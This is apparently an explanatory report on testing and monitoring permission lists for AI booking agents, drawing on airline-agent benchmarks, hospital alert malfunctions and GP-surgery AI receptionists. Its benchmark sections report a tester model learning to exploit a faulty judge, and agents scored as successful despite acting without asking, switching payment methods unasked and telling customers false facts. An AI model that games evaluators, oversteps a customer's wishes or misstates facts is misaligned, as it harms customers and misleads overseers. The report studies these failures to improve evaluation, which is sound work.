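$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a permission list passes $n$ tests with no failures, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 clean tests support a failure rate under 1%, because a list that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 4.9% of the time.

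| Clean result | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 25 tests | 12% |
| 49 tests | 6% |
| 300 tests | 1% |
| 3,000 tests | 0.1% |

AgentTrustCI accepted all 25 of its valid cases, and the rules in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* blocked none of 49 reference writes. Even if those cases were random samples of real traffic, the over-blocking rates could be as high as 12% and 6%. They weren't random samples, and Gupta warns that the result doesn't estimate a false-alarm rate in real use.

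The formula assumes independent tests. A permission check with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same call every time, so running one case 300 times is a single test. Running 50 benchmark tasks six times each isn't 300 independent tests either, because the six runs of a task share a customer, a reservation and usually a difficulty. If the six runs always gave the same result, the bound would be $3/50$, or 6%. The formula also doesn't apply to a hand-written table, because its cases aren't independent. The table shows which rules work, but estimating how often the list is wrong requires a random sample of real calls.

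Each error rate also needs its own sample size. Suppose an operator samples 300 attempted writes, of which 30 are forbidden and 270 are permitted. If the test finds no errors, the results support a wrongful-write rate under 10% and an over-blocking rate under about 1.1%. Showing that the wrongful-write rate is under 1% would take 3,000 attempts at the same mix.

The calculation still works after one failure, but the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so the operator needs roughly 475 tests in all to support "under 1%". An operator who instead fixes the mistake and reports the same 300 cases as clean has shown only that the fix works on those cases.

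### Testing the agent and the list together

A table of test calls goes straight to the permission check, so it can't show whether an agent asks for confirmation, quotes the right price or keeps internal fare codes private. The tester has to talk to the agent to check these, and *PROBE* compares several ways to do that on its fictional booking service. Four of its 20 policies need judgement, including the rule that a customer must explicitly confirm any change.

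The researchers trained a small language model to play a customer and rewarded it for getting the booking agent to break as many different policies as possible. It saw only the conversation, as a real customer would. Each tester had 50 conversations of up to eight turns. In the final comparison, fixed programs scored all 20 policies:

| Tester | Policies it got the agent to break |
|---|---|
| Fixed script | 1 of 20 |
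| Fixed script by an expert who knew what breaks each policy | 11 of 20 |
| Larger model without training | 7 of 20 |
| Larger model with a few example conversations | 9 of 20 |
| Small model, trained | 11 of 20 |
| Larger model as a cooperative customer | 12 of 20 |

Surprisingly, the cooperative customer was the best test of the agent, by one policy. It tried to complete its booking, and some policies can only be broken at that stage.

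The other testers rarely got that far. In the 50 conversations with one of the trained models, the agent searched for flights 461 times, held a seat 6 times, booked 3 times and cancelled nothing. In one conversation the tester kept asking for eight seats, but the agent never tried to book, so the conversation gave no evidence about whether the passenger limit worked. This is a good reason to test the list separately, with a program that submits a booking for eight passengers directly to the check. The researchers also suggest starting some conversations with a booking already in the database, so that the agent can cancel it in one step.

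*PROBE* also shows that a language model can be an unreliable judge. During training, a model scored the four policies that need judgement. Two of the researchers later labelled 208 examples by hand and disagreed on one. The judge agreed with their labels only 39.6% of the time. It reported violations in 77% of the examples, while the researchers found them in 20%. None of the violations it reported for the confirmation policy was real. Under one training method, the tester learned to exploit the judge's errors. The number of confirmation violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but the fixed program verified none of them.

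### Successes that broke the rules

Many benchmarks for booking agents avoid judges by comparing the final state of the database with the expected one. This takes few resources and is repeatable, but it doesn't check the steps the agent took. *Soteria* (2026), a system that plans an agent's steps in advance, gives an example from airline task 7 in τ²-bench. An unguarded agent cancelled two reservations without first checking whether anyone had flown or whether the tickets qualified. It got full credit because the reference solution cancels them too. Across the 50 airline tasks, that agent broke the rules in *Soteria* 29 times.

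Cao and colleagues, who work at the travel-technology company Amadeus, looked for such cases systematically in March 2026. They ran three models on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, four times per task. A language model then read each conversation along with the policy. A success counted only if the agent had followed the policy, described the policy and the data truthfully, done what it said it did, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's successes failed this test. For the airline, the success rates changed as follows:

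| Model | Success by the benchmark's score | Success with procedure followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% |

This judge was much better than the one in *PROBE*. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. They didn't do the same for the successes it passed, so it may have missed some. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably break procedure less often.

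In one of the 131 cases, a customer asked for a refund to a travel certificate. The airline's system rejected the certificate, and the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking. It had also told the customer that a flight leaving at 11 p.m. left at 5 p.m. The agent still got full marks because the flights, cabin and payment method in the database matched the reference solution. In another case, a customer claimed to be a gold member. The agent looked up the customer's record and found "regular", but then transferred the customer to staff with a note describing them as a gold member. This was also scored as a success because the database hadn't changed.

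A permission list would have prevented only some of these failures. An ask rule tied to the payment method would have stopped the switch to the gift card, but no list of tool calls can correct a wrong departure time in a message. In 50 of the 131 cases, the agent's actions or decisions broke the policy, including some needless handovers to staff. Most of the other cases involved false statements. An operator who tests only the list will miss many of the ways an agent can mistreat a customer.

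Scoring the final database can also penalise correct behaviour. One customer wanted to cancel a ticket, which the airline's rules didn't allow. The agent correctly refused and offered a new booking. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book, and the agent got full marks. If it had made the booking, it would have scored zero, because the expected database contained no new reservation. A permission list tuned to that score would block a legitimate sale.

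Benchmarks still leave policy compliance out of the score. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested in November how well AI models build agents for businesses. In its airline task, an agent succeeds if the database ends in exactly the expected state and the customer has heard every required fact. A model also judges policy compliance, but the recorded result "carries zero weight" so that the τ²-bench score stays unchanged and the numbers remain comparable. A developer who tunes an agent to raise that score therefore gains nothing by making it ask before it books.

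Srivastava and colleagues also had the models write their own tests while building the agents. In 86 of 132 builds, the agent soon reached a nearly perfect score on its builder's tests, which typically had only seven or eight cases. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the builder, the airline agents' scores on those tests rose by 37.4 points on average, while their scores on the benchmark's hidden cases rose by 6.0. People who write permission lists probably have the same weakness, because they test the cases they had in mind when they wrote the rules. Someone else should write at least the boundary cases, working from the airline's policy without seeing the list.

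## Lists in clinical alert systems

Booking agents are too new for anyone to have studied one of their permission lists for ten years, but hospital prescribing software has a much longer record. It compares doctors' orders with lists of drugs and tests and shows an alert when a rule matches. Researchers have spent years documenting its failures. The alerts are fixed rules written by people, not AI agents, and they don't use a language model. They are relevant to booking agents because they are automated checks on actions, and a change in someone else's system can break them without anyone noticing.

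### Value sets

A value set is a list of codes (drugs, routes, tests) that a rule treats as one category. An alert about smoking, for example, might look for patients who smoke and take nothing from the value set "drugs that help people stop smoking". Some value sets trigger an alert and others prevent it. If $R$ is the set of codes in a patient's record, $V$ the triggering set and $E$ the set of exceptions, a typical rule is

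$$\text{alert} \iff (R \cap V \neq \emptyset) \,\wedge\, (R \cap E = \emptyset)$$

Most alerts resemble an ask rule, because the doctor can override them. Others remind the doctor to do something, such as order a test, and a permission check can't give reminders.

### The amiodarone reminder

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often disturbs the thyroid gland. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore had a reminder in its own record system. If a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no thyroid test in the past year, the software suggested one.

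In November 2009 the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the reminder rule that used the old code. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that they found the fault in February 2013, when one of them was demonstrating the software with this reminder and it failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

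The failure was gradual, which helps explain why it lasted so long. Patients already taking amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so their reminders continued. Only patients who started the drug after the change had the new code, and the rule wouldn't have applied to them for another year anyway. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as old patients stopped the drug and new ones started it.

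To estimate how many reminders were lost, Wright and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily counts from before and after the fault, adjusting for weekends. The line predicted 33,293 reminders during the fault, and the software produced 23,519, so about 9,774 (29%) were missing. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can trigger the same reminder many times.

They also asked hospitals' chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for clinical software, about similar faults. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction, and 11 saw four or more a year. Eighteen blamed changes to codes or data fields, and 18 blamed upgrades of the record system. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small, and officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, so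 93% is a poor estimate for hospitals in general. But Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns, including trouble with code updates, across different organisations and record systems.

Wrong codes can also come from another organisation's software. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes a case from when only some of the department's hospitals had moved to a new record system. The new system sent each patient's drug codes to a shared database, and hospitals still on the old system used those codes to check for allergies and dangerous combinations. A programming error attached wrong codes to prescriptions filled by the mail-order pharmacy.

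Staff discovered the errors, which went back to October 2020, on 31 March 2023. A repair a week later corrected new prescriptions but not the stored ones. About 120,000 patients had wrong data, and some 67,000 of them had also received prescriptions at hospitals that relied on it. The department doesn't know whether any of them came to harm. The original tests had checked that the data arrived, but not that it was still correct when the older hospitals read it.

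### One missed alert and one false alert

The same drug can need different rules depending on its route, the way it enters the body. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) collects nine malfunctions from several organisations. Most of the malfunctions involved a value set that ignored the route.

One organisation's software alerted doctors when a patient smoked and wasn't taking any drug to help them stop. It identified these drugs using a value set defined by ingredient, which included varenicline, sold as an anti-smoking pill since 2006. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, it joined the value set automatically. The software then treated smokers who used the spray for dry eyes as if they were on anti-smoking treatment, and didn't alert their doctors.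 One of the researchers found the fault only because he saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked his organisation's lists.

The false alert concerned cyclosporine. Given by mouth or into a vein, the drug suppresses the immune system after a transplant, and doctors have to monitor its level in the blood. When it is given as eye drops for dry eyes, very little reaches the blood, so monitoring is unnecessary. The alert's value set included both forms, so the software recommended blood tests for people using eye drops. Doctors overrode the alert with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the hospital restricted the rule to the oral and intravenous forms.

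An entry that doesn't belong on a list suppresses alerts if it is an exception, as varenicline was, and causes unnecessary alerts if it is a trigger, as cyclosporine was. Missing entries have the reverse effects. The reminders stopped because the new amiodarone code was missing from a trigger list. At the same Boston hospital, another alert suggested drugs such as aspirin for heart patients who weren't already taking one. After a server restarted in 2012, the service that classified drugs returned an empty list for this category. The alert then appeared for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already on aspirin, and fired 94,343 times in 19 days instead of the expected 24,751.

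| Mistake in the value set | Set that triggers the alert | Set of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a code it shouldn't | False alerts (cyclosporine eye drops) | Missed alerts (varenicline spray) |
| Lacks a code it should have | Missed alerts (amiodarone) | False alerts (the empty drug category) |

One of the nine faults was in a scheduling tool. When COVID-19 vaccine was scarce, one organisation gave priority to people whose immune systems were weakened by steroids. Its tool also counted people who had received a steroid injection into a sore joint, which has little effect on the immune system.

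Wright and colleagues recommend that rule writers decide whether the route matters for each drug in a rule. They advise considering a route restriction even for drugs with only one route today, since the varenicline list was correct for years until the spray existed. Hospitals can also search existing value sets for drugs listed in both whole-body and local forms, because such sets are often wrong. New drugs enter these databases daily or weekly, so an automatic report should flag any new route for an existing drug.

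Adding a route restriction everywhere would cause other faults, though. One organisation's software warned doctors about duplicate drugs only when both were given by the same route. It therefore gave no warning when a doctor prescribed an anticoagulant injection to a patient already taking an anticoagulant pill, a combination likely to be inappropriate.

### A change of supplier

Many hospitals buy their drug rules from a company. Samsung Medical Center in Seoul changed suppliers in May 2019, and *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares alerts in its emergency department before and after the change. The new product cost less and covered fewer drugs. It also lacked the old product's disease alerts, which warn that a drug doesn't suit the patient's illness, and its duplication alerts, which warn that the patient is already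 getting the same treatment.

| | Old supplier | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Drug entries, all alert types | 113,340 | 42,656 |
| Entries for disease alerts | 5,208 | 0 |
| Entries for duplication alerts | 467 | 0 |
| Alerts per 100 orders | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| Alerts that doctors overrode | 60.8% | 67.4% |

The list shrank by 62% but alerts became more frequent, so the alert total was a poor measure of how much the new product checked. The increase came largely from rules that suited the department badly. Orders for one strength of sodium bicarbonate triggered alerts 0.1% of the time before the change and 57.5% after it, because the new dose limit was far below what emergency doctors give for severe acidosis. Alerts for some other drugs became less frequent. For the painkiller ketorolac, they fell from 62.2% of orders to 8.3%, because the old supplier's maximum dose was 15 mg and the department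 used 30 mg.

Jung and colleagues didn't study whether patients fared better or worse, and the pandemic changed who came to the department during the second period. They say a hospital can hardly predict such effects, because the suppliers don't disclose their rules. A hospital can still count alerts separately by type and by drug, which makes it easy to see when a type falls to zero on the day of the switch.

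### Why a silent rule goes unnoticed

Doctors can see a wrong alert on the screen, but when no alert appears, they can't tell whether the rule found no problem or has stopped working. Each doctor also sees too few patients on amiodarone to notice that the reminders have become rarer.

Two of the four malfunctions in the 2016 paper by Wright and colleagues produced unnecessary alerts. In one, a programmer's cleanup during a software upgrade led to 1.24 million alerts when about 381,000 were expected. The system suggested mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy. Users complained at once, and the hospital fixed the fault within days. In the other, users reported unnecessary aspirin alerts almost immediately, but finding the cause took several weeks.

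The two silent faults each lasted more than a year. Besides the amiodarone alert, the hospital lost a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, a test Massachusetts law requires. Somebody, apparently by accident, had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without choosing any values for them. The conditions were therefore always false, and the reminder did not appear for 850 days, leaving an estimated 176,708 alerts missing. Somebody later removed the conditions. Neither change was recorded, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

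Published reports probably overrepresent malfunctions that users notice and underrepresent silent ones. In the survey, 24 of the 29 officers had learned of malfunctions from users, 9 from regular testing and 6 from reports on how the alerts performed. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* quotes the same research group on 68 malfunctions from US institutions, which were most often discovered through user reports.

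Doctors' comments are still a good way to find over-active rules. In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read what users typed when they overrode alerts, and examined every rule with at least ten comments. They report that this exposed malfunctions in 26% of all the rules active in the system. The method can't find a rule that has stopped producing alerts, because nobody overrides an alert that doesn't appear.

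An override alone is much weaker evidence of a faulty alert than a comment. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is sensible and doesn't mean the alert was wrong. Doctors who saw the alert ordered what it recommended more often than those who didn't see it (49.9% against 34.6%), often outside the alert window. The alert's main fault was its timing, since it blocked the screen as soon as the doctor opened the patient's record.

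### Counting alerts over time

Counting alerts can reveal both kinds of fault. After the amiodarone discovery, the Boston team graphed daily alerts for each of the hospital's 201 active rules, and the gap in the lead reminders stood out immediately.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, did the same for 226 rules at a hospital in Oregon, using up to five years of monthly counts. Twenty-one graphs looked odd. Four turned out to be malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained. No user or analyst had noticed any of the four:

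- An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. Routine maintenance put the real entry on the list, doctors chose that one, and the alerts fell from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than 10.
- Staff switch a flu vaccine reminder off after each season, and in two years nobody switched it back on. The analyst who normally did so was on leave both times.
- A reminder to record cancer patients' height stopped when the hospital retired the department's code in its billing and scheduling records.
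- Alerts about drugs for heart disease at least doubled after somebody edited the rule. The edit added more exceptions, which should have reduced them, and nobody could explain the rise.

A program can do some of this work with a control chart, which marks the range in which a count should normally stay. If a rule produces $\bar c$ alerts in an average month and nothing has changed, nearly all months should fall between

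$$\bar c - 3\sqrt{\bar c} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar c + 3\sqrt{\bar c}$$

For a rule that averages 80 alerts a month, the range is 53 to 107, so a month with 10 alerts is a fault. The charts also flag long runs of months on one side of the average, which can catch smaller changes.

Kassakian and colleagues could apply the charts to 154 of the 226 rules. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 odd graphs they could be used on, and 44 others that the human reviewer had considered normal. This gives a sensitivity of 95% and a precision of 29%, but both figures measure agreement with one reviewer's judgment, not with confirmed malfunctions. The charts couldn't handle the flu reminder, because its count is supposed to rise and fall with the season. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tried six more elaborate models in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*.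 All six found the known malfunctions in four alerts, according to *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, although finding known faults is easier than finding new ones.

A more recent method begins with overrides. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, applied it at the Mayo Clinic to alerts from January to June 2023. It has three stages:

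1. **Screen.** The team listed the hospital's alerts and kept those that interrupt the user, about 1,500 of roughly 3,125. They left out the standard warnings about drug interactions and allergies.
2. **Identify.** They ranked the alerts by how often users overrode them and plotted the trends. Eleven of the 1,500 caused nearly half of all overrides. Eight were stable and three had risen sharply. A panel of more than thirty clinicians and technical staff then reviewed the worst ones, and smaller groups investigated any that the panel couldn't explain.
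3. **Correct.** They chose which alerts to change, recommended a remedy and asked for a clinical owner for each alert.

One of the three rising alerts warned nurses when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection on record. It jumped in April 2023 and came to account for almost 10% of overrides. The technical staff found no errors in the rule or changes to it. The Mayo Clinic had ended universal masking at about that time, and nurses at the worst-affected site also thought checking isolation wasn't their job. The team recommended sending the alert only to infection-control staff, but gave no before-and-after figures for the change.

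This method is quick, since one meeting can review the alerts that cause the most trouble. It would probably have missed the amiodarone fault, because a rule that stops producing alerts gets no overrides and falls to the bottom of the ranking.

### How far this applies to booking agents

The hospital faults are most relevant to travel companies with many rules. Kassakian and colleagues confirmed 4 malfunctions in 8,300 rule-months (one rule in use for one month), or one per 2,075. At that rate, the combined airline list, with 12 entries, would break about once in 14 years. If all nine unexplained graphs were also faults, the list would break about once in four and a half years. A company with 12 rules for each of 50 airlines has 600 rules and could expect a fault every three or four months. These figures are rough because airlines may change their systems more or less often than hospitals,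 and some faults never show up in the counts.

Rules that fail silently are more dangerous for booking agents than the hospital evidence suggests. When the amiodarone reminder failed, a doctor could still remember to order the test, but a booking agent whose deny rule has stopped matching makes the forbidden change.

Over-active rules would probably be harder to notice too, because few customers know the fare rules as well as doctors know that eye drops don't need blood tests. The closest substitute for the doctors' comments is a note from the staff who take over refused requests, if the operator gives them somewhere to write it.

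Counting refusals works for booking agents, but many rules block too few calls for a control chart to detect a drop. The chart's lower limit, $\bar c - 3\sqrt{\bar c}$, is above zero only if the average count $\bar c$ is more than 9, so a rule that averages three refusals a week can fall to none without crossing it. The operator can instead measure how long a rule goes without a refusal. If refusals arrive independently at an average of $\lambda$ a week, the chance of none in $t$ weeks is $e^{-\lambda t}$. At three a week, one empty week has a 5% chance and means little, but three in a row have a chance of about 1 in 8,000.

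Even a clear drop can have an innocent cause, but a test call shows whether the check still works. The operator can send the check a forbidden change to a test booking every day and raise an alarm if the check permits it. The amiodarone fault was found in much the same way, through test patients.

The program should make a new booking for each test, so that the booking has the airline's current codes. A test patient who had started amiodarone before November 2009 would have kept code 40, so the reminder would have appeared for that patient while failing for every new one. Likewise, if an airline renames basic economy to "economy light" but leaves existing tickets alone, a test booking from last year will still trigger the old rule.

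## Agents that book medical appointments

An agent that books medical appointments talks to patients before any doctor or nurse has heard from them, whereas a hospital alert goes to a doctor, who can ignore it if it makes no sense. US patients can now book through AI assistants such as Google's Gemini, and some GP (family doctor) surgeries in England have an AI receptionist that answers the phone. Like the airline's agent, these agents have few tools, but the facts that determine what they may book are harder to check.

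### Referrals, visit types and urgency

Unlike an airline seat, which anyone can buy, an empty clinic slot is open only to some patients. In TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?*, Maggie Gentry of Community Health Network, a US health system, calls medical booking "a gated process" because the provider, the specialty and the referral process all control it.

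A referral rule is a state rule that checks the patient's record for a referral, because some specialists see only patients referred by another doctor. The rule wrongly blocks a booking if the referral is still in another organisation's system.

The visit type, such as a first consultation, a repeat visit or a vaccination, determines how long the slot lasts and whom the patient sees. The agent has to work out the type from the patient's request. A patient who books a ten-minute repeat visit for a new problem may have to come back another day.

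No record shows how urgent a request is, because the symptom may have started that morning. The patient may not know the symptom matters, and may mention it in passing while asking for a routine slot. Refusing a forbidden flight change prevents harm, but refusing to book someone with signs of a heart attack leaves her in danger, as does booking her in for next week. The agent has to pass her to a person or tell her to call an ambulance, and permission checks are a poor way to require actions.

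### One call, checked against two lists

Suppose a surgery is choosing between these two lists for its phone agent:

```
deny-list of warning symptoms (transfer to staff, book the rest):
    chest pain, trouble breathing, slurred speech,
    weakness on one side, heavy bleeding, thoughts of suicide

allow-list of visit reasons (book, transfer the rest to staff):
    flu vaccination, blood pressure check,
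    cervical screening, routine blood test
```

Suppose a woman calls on Monday to book a blood pressure check for any day next week. She mentions that her left arm has felt heavy since breakfast and that she feels clammy, but thinks she probably slept on the arm. Her symptoms could be signs of a heart attack or a stroke.

If the check looks for the exact phrases on the deny-list, it finds none of them, and the agent books her in for the following Wednesday. The surgery could add "heavy arm", which would catch the next caller who uses those words, but other callers will say that their face has gone funny or that somebody seems to be sitting on their chest. People can describe a symptom in as many ways as they can write a command, so this deny-list misses wordings it doesn't contain, just as the ones for command-line agents do.

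A language model could compare the meaning of her words with the list, and a good one would probably connect a heavy arm with weakness on one side. That is a large improvement, but the match is now a judgement that can be wrong, and the model has only the words that the speech recognition produced.

An agent that relies on an allow-list can overlook a caller's symptoms. If a caller asks for a blood pressure check and mentions that her arm feels heavy, the agent books the appointment because blood pressure checks are on the list. It ignores the heavy arm because it reduces the call to a single list entry before checking whether the booking is allowed.

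The surgery can fix this by checking everything the caller mentioned. Let $r$ be the visit reason, $A$ the allow-list, $M$ the set of health matters that came up in the call, and $E(r)$ the matters that normally go with that reason. For a blood pressure check, $E(r)$ might contain a recent high reading or a change of tablets. Then

$$\text{book} \iff r \in A \;\wedge\; M \subseteq E(r)$$

A heavy arm isn't in $E(r)$, so the call goes to staff. A model still has to compile $M$, and it could leave the arm out. But when it notes something that it can't classify, the call goes to a person, whereas under a deny-list an unclassified remark has no effect. The difference matters on a bad line, where the word "arm" might be lost:

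| Check | Clear line | "Arm" is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-list, exact phrases | Books | Books |
| Deny-list, compared by meaning | Probably transfers | May book |
| Allow-list, requested reason only | Books | Books |
| Allow-list, whole call must fit | Transfers | Transfers |

The strict allow-list also transfers everyone who mentions a sore knee while booking a flu vaccination. This may be acceptable under the same cost comparison used for unlisted calls. If a transfer costs £3 of staff time and a missed emergency costs £100,000 (both invented figures), transferring is cheaper when more than about one in 33,000 of the transferred calls conceals an emergency. This assumes that staff answer the transferred calls. If callers wait forty minutes and some hang up, the transfers will themselves cause missed emergencies.

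The deny-list is still useful for deciding how fast to act. Under the strict allow-list, the requests about the sore knee and the heavy arm both go to staff. A deny-list of warning symptoms can move the patient with the heavy arm to the front of the queue or have the agent tell her to call an ambulance at once. If the list doesn't include the phrase she uses, she isn't moved ahead in the queue, but the agent still doesn't book her in for next week.

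Allow-lists and deny-lists don't help if a caller never mentions a symptom. A medical practice could require the agent to ask every caller whether anything has been worrying them today. A permission check can enforce this by refusing the booking until the conversation contains the question and an answer.

### Callers the AI receptionist couldn't understand

Judith Butterfield, a 71-year-old in South Yorkshire, had fragmented speech while recovering from a stroke. She told the BBC, as summarised by Digital Trends, that her surgery's AI receptionist repeatedly failed to understand her when she tried to book an appointment. It also asked her not to use speakerphone, which she needed because the stroke had affected her right side and she had one hand for the phone. After several attempts, she registered with another practice. The surgery has since withdrawn the system.

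The system is Emma, made by QuantumLoopAI. Two local branches of Healthwatch, the patients' watchdog for health services in England, looked into it. Healthwatch Rotherham found that it "does not respond well to variations in speech", including regional accents and speech impediments, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) describes calls to surgeries across South Yorkshire that use Emma or a similar system. The system answers at once, asks why the patient is ringing, takes a name, date of birth and address, and sends the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what to do, and a GP makes any clinical decision.

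This design is in effect an empty allow-list of visit reasons. Every request goes to a person, so the agent can hardly book the wrong appointment. Most of the harm patients reported came from requests that never reached anyone. This is a kind of over-blocking that permission lists can't prevent, because the speech recognition fails before there is a request to check.

The system couldn't understand one patient's answers in four separate calls. When it mishears, it may ask callers to spell words, sometimes with the phonetic alphabet. This is reasonable because a misheard drug name could lead to the wrong medicine. But Healthwatch Doncaster points out that people with strong local accents or names that are uncommon in English have to spell most often.

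Another patient, in serious pain, rang the surgery because she needed to be seen that day and its app had offered an appointment a week later. The system kept repeating itself, then told her to go to the hospital's emergency department. She hung up in tears, and the surgery's figures include her call among those answered.

A surgery that relies on those figures will underestimate the problem, because they leave out people who give up and people who change surgery without complaining. Quieter phones and a busier front desk are better signs, and several surgeries that noticed them moved staff downstairs. At one surgery, people who had queued at the door took the same-day appointments while others were still answering the system's questions on the phone. Patients accused each other of jumping the queue, and the surgery stopped booking same-day appointments in person, which removed the one route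 that had worked for people who couldn't use the phone system. It has since switched the system off.

#### The list of people who skip the system

Surgeries can keep an allow-list of phone numbers whose calls always go to a person. Practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that this list was one of the most valuable things they had. Like the other lists, it depends on the quality of its entries.

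Almost no patient knows that the list exists. Healthwatch Doncaster handled complaints about vulnerable people who were on it without knowing. Some surgeries accept requests to join only by email or online form, so people who can't use digital systems have to use one to avoid the AI receptionist. The list also identifies callers by phone number, so a patient who changes her number or rings from her daughter's phone will presumably get the AI receptionist again.

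Other settings control how easily a caller can reach a person, including which words trigger a transfer and how many times the caller has to ask. Suppliers said that a surgery can adjust that number, and some clinicians argue that one request should be enough. A caller who mentions having no smartphone or internet isn't automatically transferred unless the surgery changes that setting. Most of the surgeries had never checked these settings.

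QuantumLoopAI says callers can ask for a member of staff at any time. According to Dagens PS's *Patienterna lägger på*, a Swedish report on the same case, the company also says a call should go to reception if the system can't understand what the patient wants. That is the right default, but it only works if the system detects its own failure. If it mishears a name with high confidence, this rule won't transfer the call. The simplest protection is a limit that doesn't depend on the system's confidence, such as a transfer after two repeated questions or ninety seconds without a completed request.

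#### How strong the evidence is

Healthwatch Doncaster warns that people tend to contact it when something has gone wrong, although more than one person at more than one surgery raised each problem it describes. It also heard from people, especially younger patients, who much prefer the system because they never have to queue. QuantumLoopAI says more than 90% of patients report an improvement, but the figure is less informative because it leaves out people who hung up.

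Surgeries disagree about these systems. One in Doncaster is happy with its system. One in Sheffield and the surgery with the queue at the door both tried a system and switched it off. At first, the manager of a Barnsley surgery wanted to stop, but after six months she said she would do it again. Cellan-Jones's *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* reports that the Gordon House surgery in London has given two months' notice to end its use of Emma. Healthwatch Doncaster thinks the difference is whether a surgery has somebody who reads the system's output, reports mistakes and checks the corrections, which it describes as realistically a full-time job. That is plausible, and it matches hospitals' experience with alerts, but a handful of interviews can't separate the effect of such a person from the effect of having younger patients.

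None of these accounts gives the rate at which an AI receptionist misses emergencies. Even if a system caught every emergency in a sample, the sample would need to include about 300 emergencies to support a miss rate under 1%. If one call in 500 describes an emergency, clinicians would have to review about 150,000 recorded calls to find that many, which would be expensive. Testing with actors with scripted symptoms and a range of accents would be much cheaper, but real callers are more likely to describe a symptom such as a heavy arm in an unexpected way.

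BJGP Life's opinion piece *AI in primary care* argues that language models currently work best as secretaries and need far more work before they can be patients' first point of contact. An AI receptionist fills both roles, because it takes messages like a secretary and is also the only contact for a caller it can't understand.

Few rules apply specifically to these agents. NHS North East London (2026), which plans local health services, tells practices to carry out clinical safety checks before using one and to seek assurances about reliability, for example that the system will work 99.9% of the time in core hours. That allows about three minutes of failure in a 52-hour week, and the practice has to arrange for someone to answer calls during that time. In the European Union, AI used for emergency triage counts as high-risk and carries duties of testing, logging and human oversight. The Next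 Web notes that these duties don't apply to a booking line. An agent that moves callers up the queue because of their symptoms is arguably doing triage, so adding a list of warning symptoms could change which rules apply.

### The unticked box

Community Health Network runs urgent-care centres, which treat problems that need attention soon but aren't emergencies. To book a slot online, patients must tick a box confirming that their symptoms are not an emergency. TechTarget reports that patients who missed the box got stuck in a loop, with nothing on the site to show what was wrong.

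The box is a reasonable rule. It blocks bookings by default and allows one when the patient has made a statement that only the patient can make. The fault was blocking a booking without giving a reason, which people need as much as agents do.

The network then added AI agents that detect when somebody abandons a booking. The agents ask how far the patient will travel and when the patient is free, and they show patients who missed the box how to go back and tick it. The tool gets about 4,300 views a month, and 95% of users say they are satisfied.

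Satisfaction doesn't show whether the box still works as a safety check. A patient who hears "tick this to continue" will probably tick it, whatever the symptoms. An agent that helps people past a safety question should ask it again in plain words and never tick the box for the patient. TechTarget's article doesn't give the share of patients the centres had to send on to an emergency department before and after they started using agents, which would settle the matter.

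### What Zocdoc lets an agent do

The organisation that owns the calendar can also set limits, which apply regardless of the rules set by the agent's operator. Since 28 October 2026, outside AI agents have been able to search for providers and book on Zocdoc, a US platform that lets patients book with more than 200,000 doctors and other providers. Hughes (2026), in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, reports that agents must first register with the company and get the patient's consent before they book or cancel. Agent traffic on the platform had grown nearly 30-fold since July.

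Zocdoc's *Appointments*, the technical documentation for developers, shows how a program makes a booking:

1. The program obtains a token, a digital pass that lists what its holder may do. Creating an appointment requires the permission `external.appointment.write`.
2. It asks Zocdoc's availability service for open times with a particular provider at a particular location.
3. It submits one of those times along with a visit reason, the provider and location, and the patient's details. Zocdoc accepts only times that came from its availability service.
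4. Zocdoc returns an appointment number. The program uses it to follow the booking's status, which in the documentation's example is still "pending", or to cancel.

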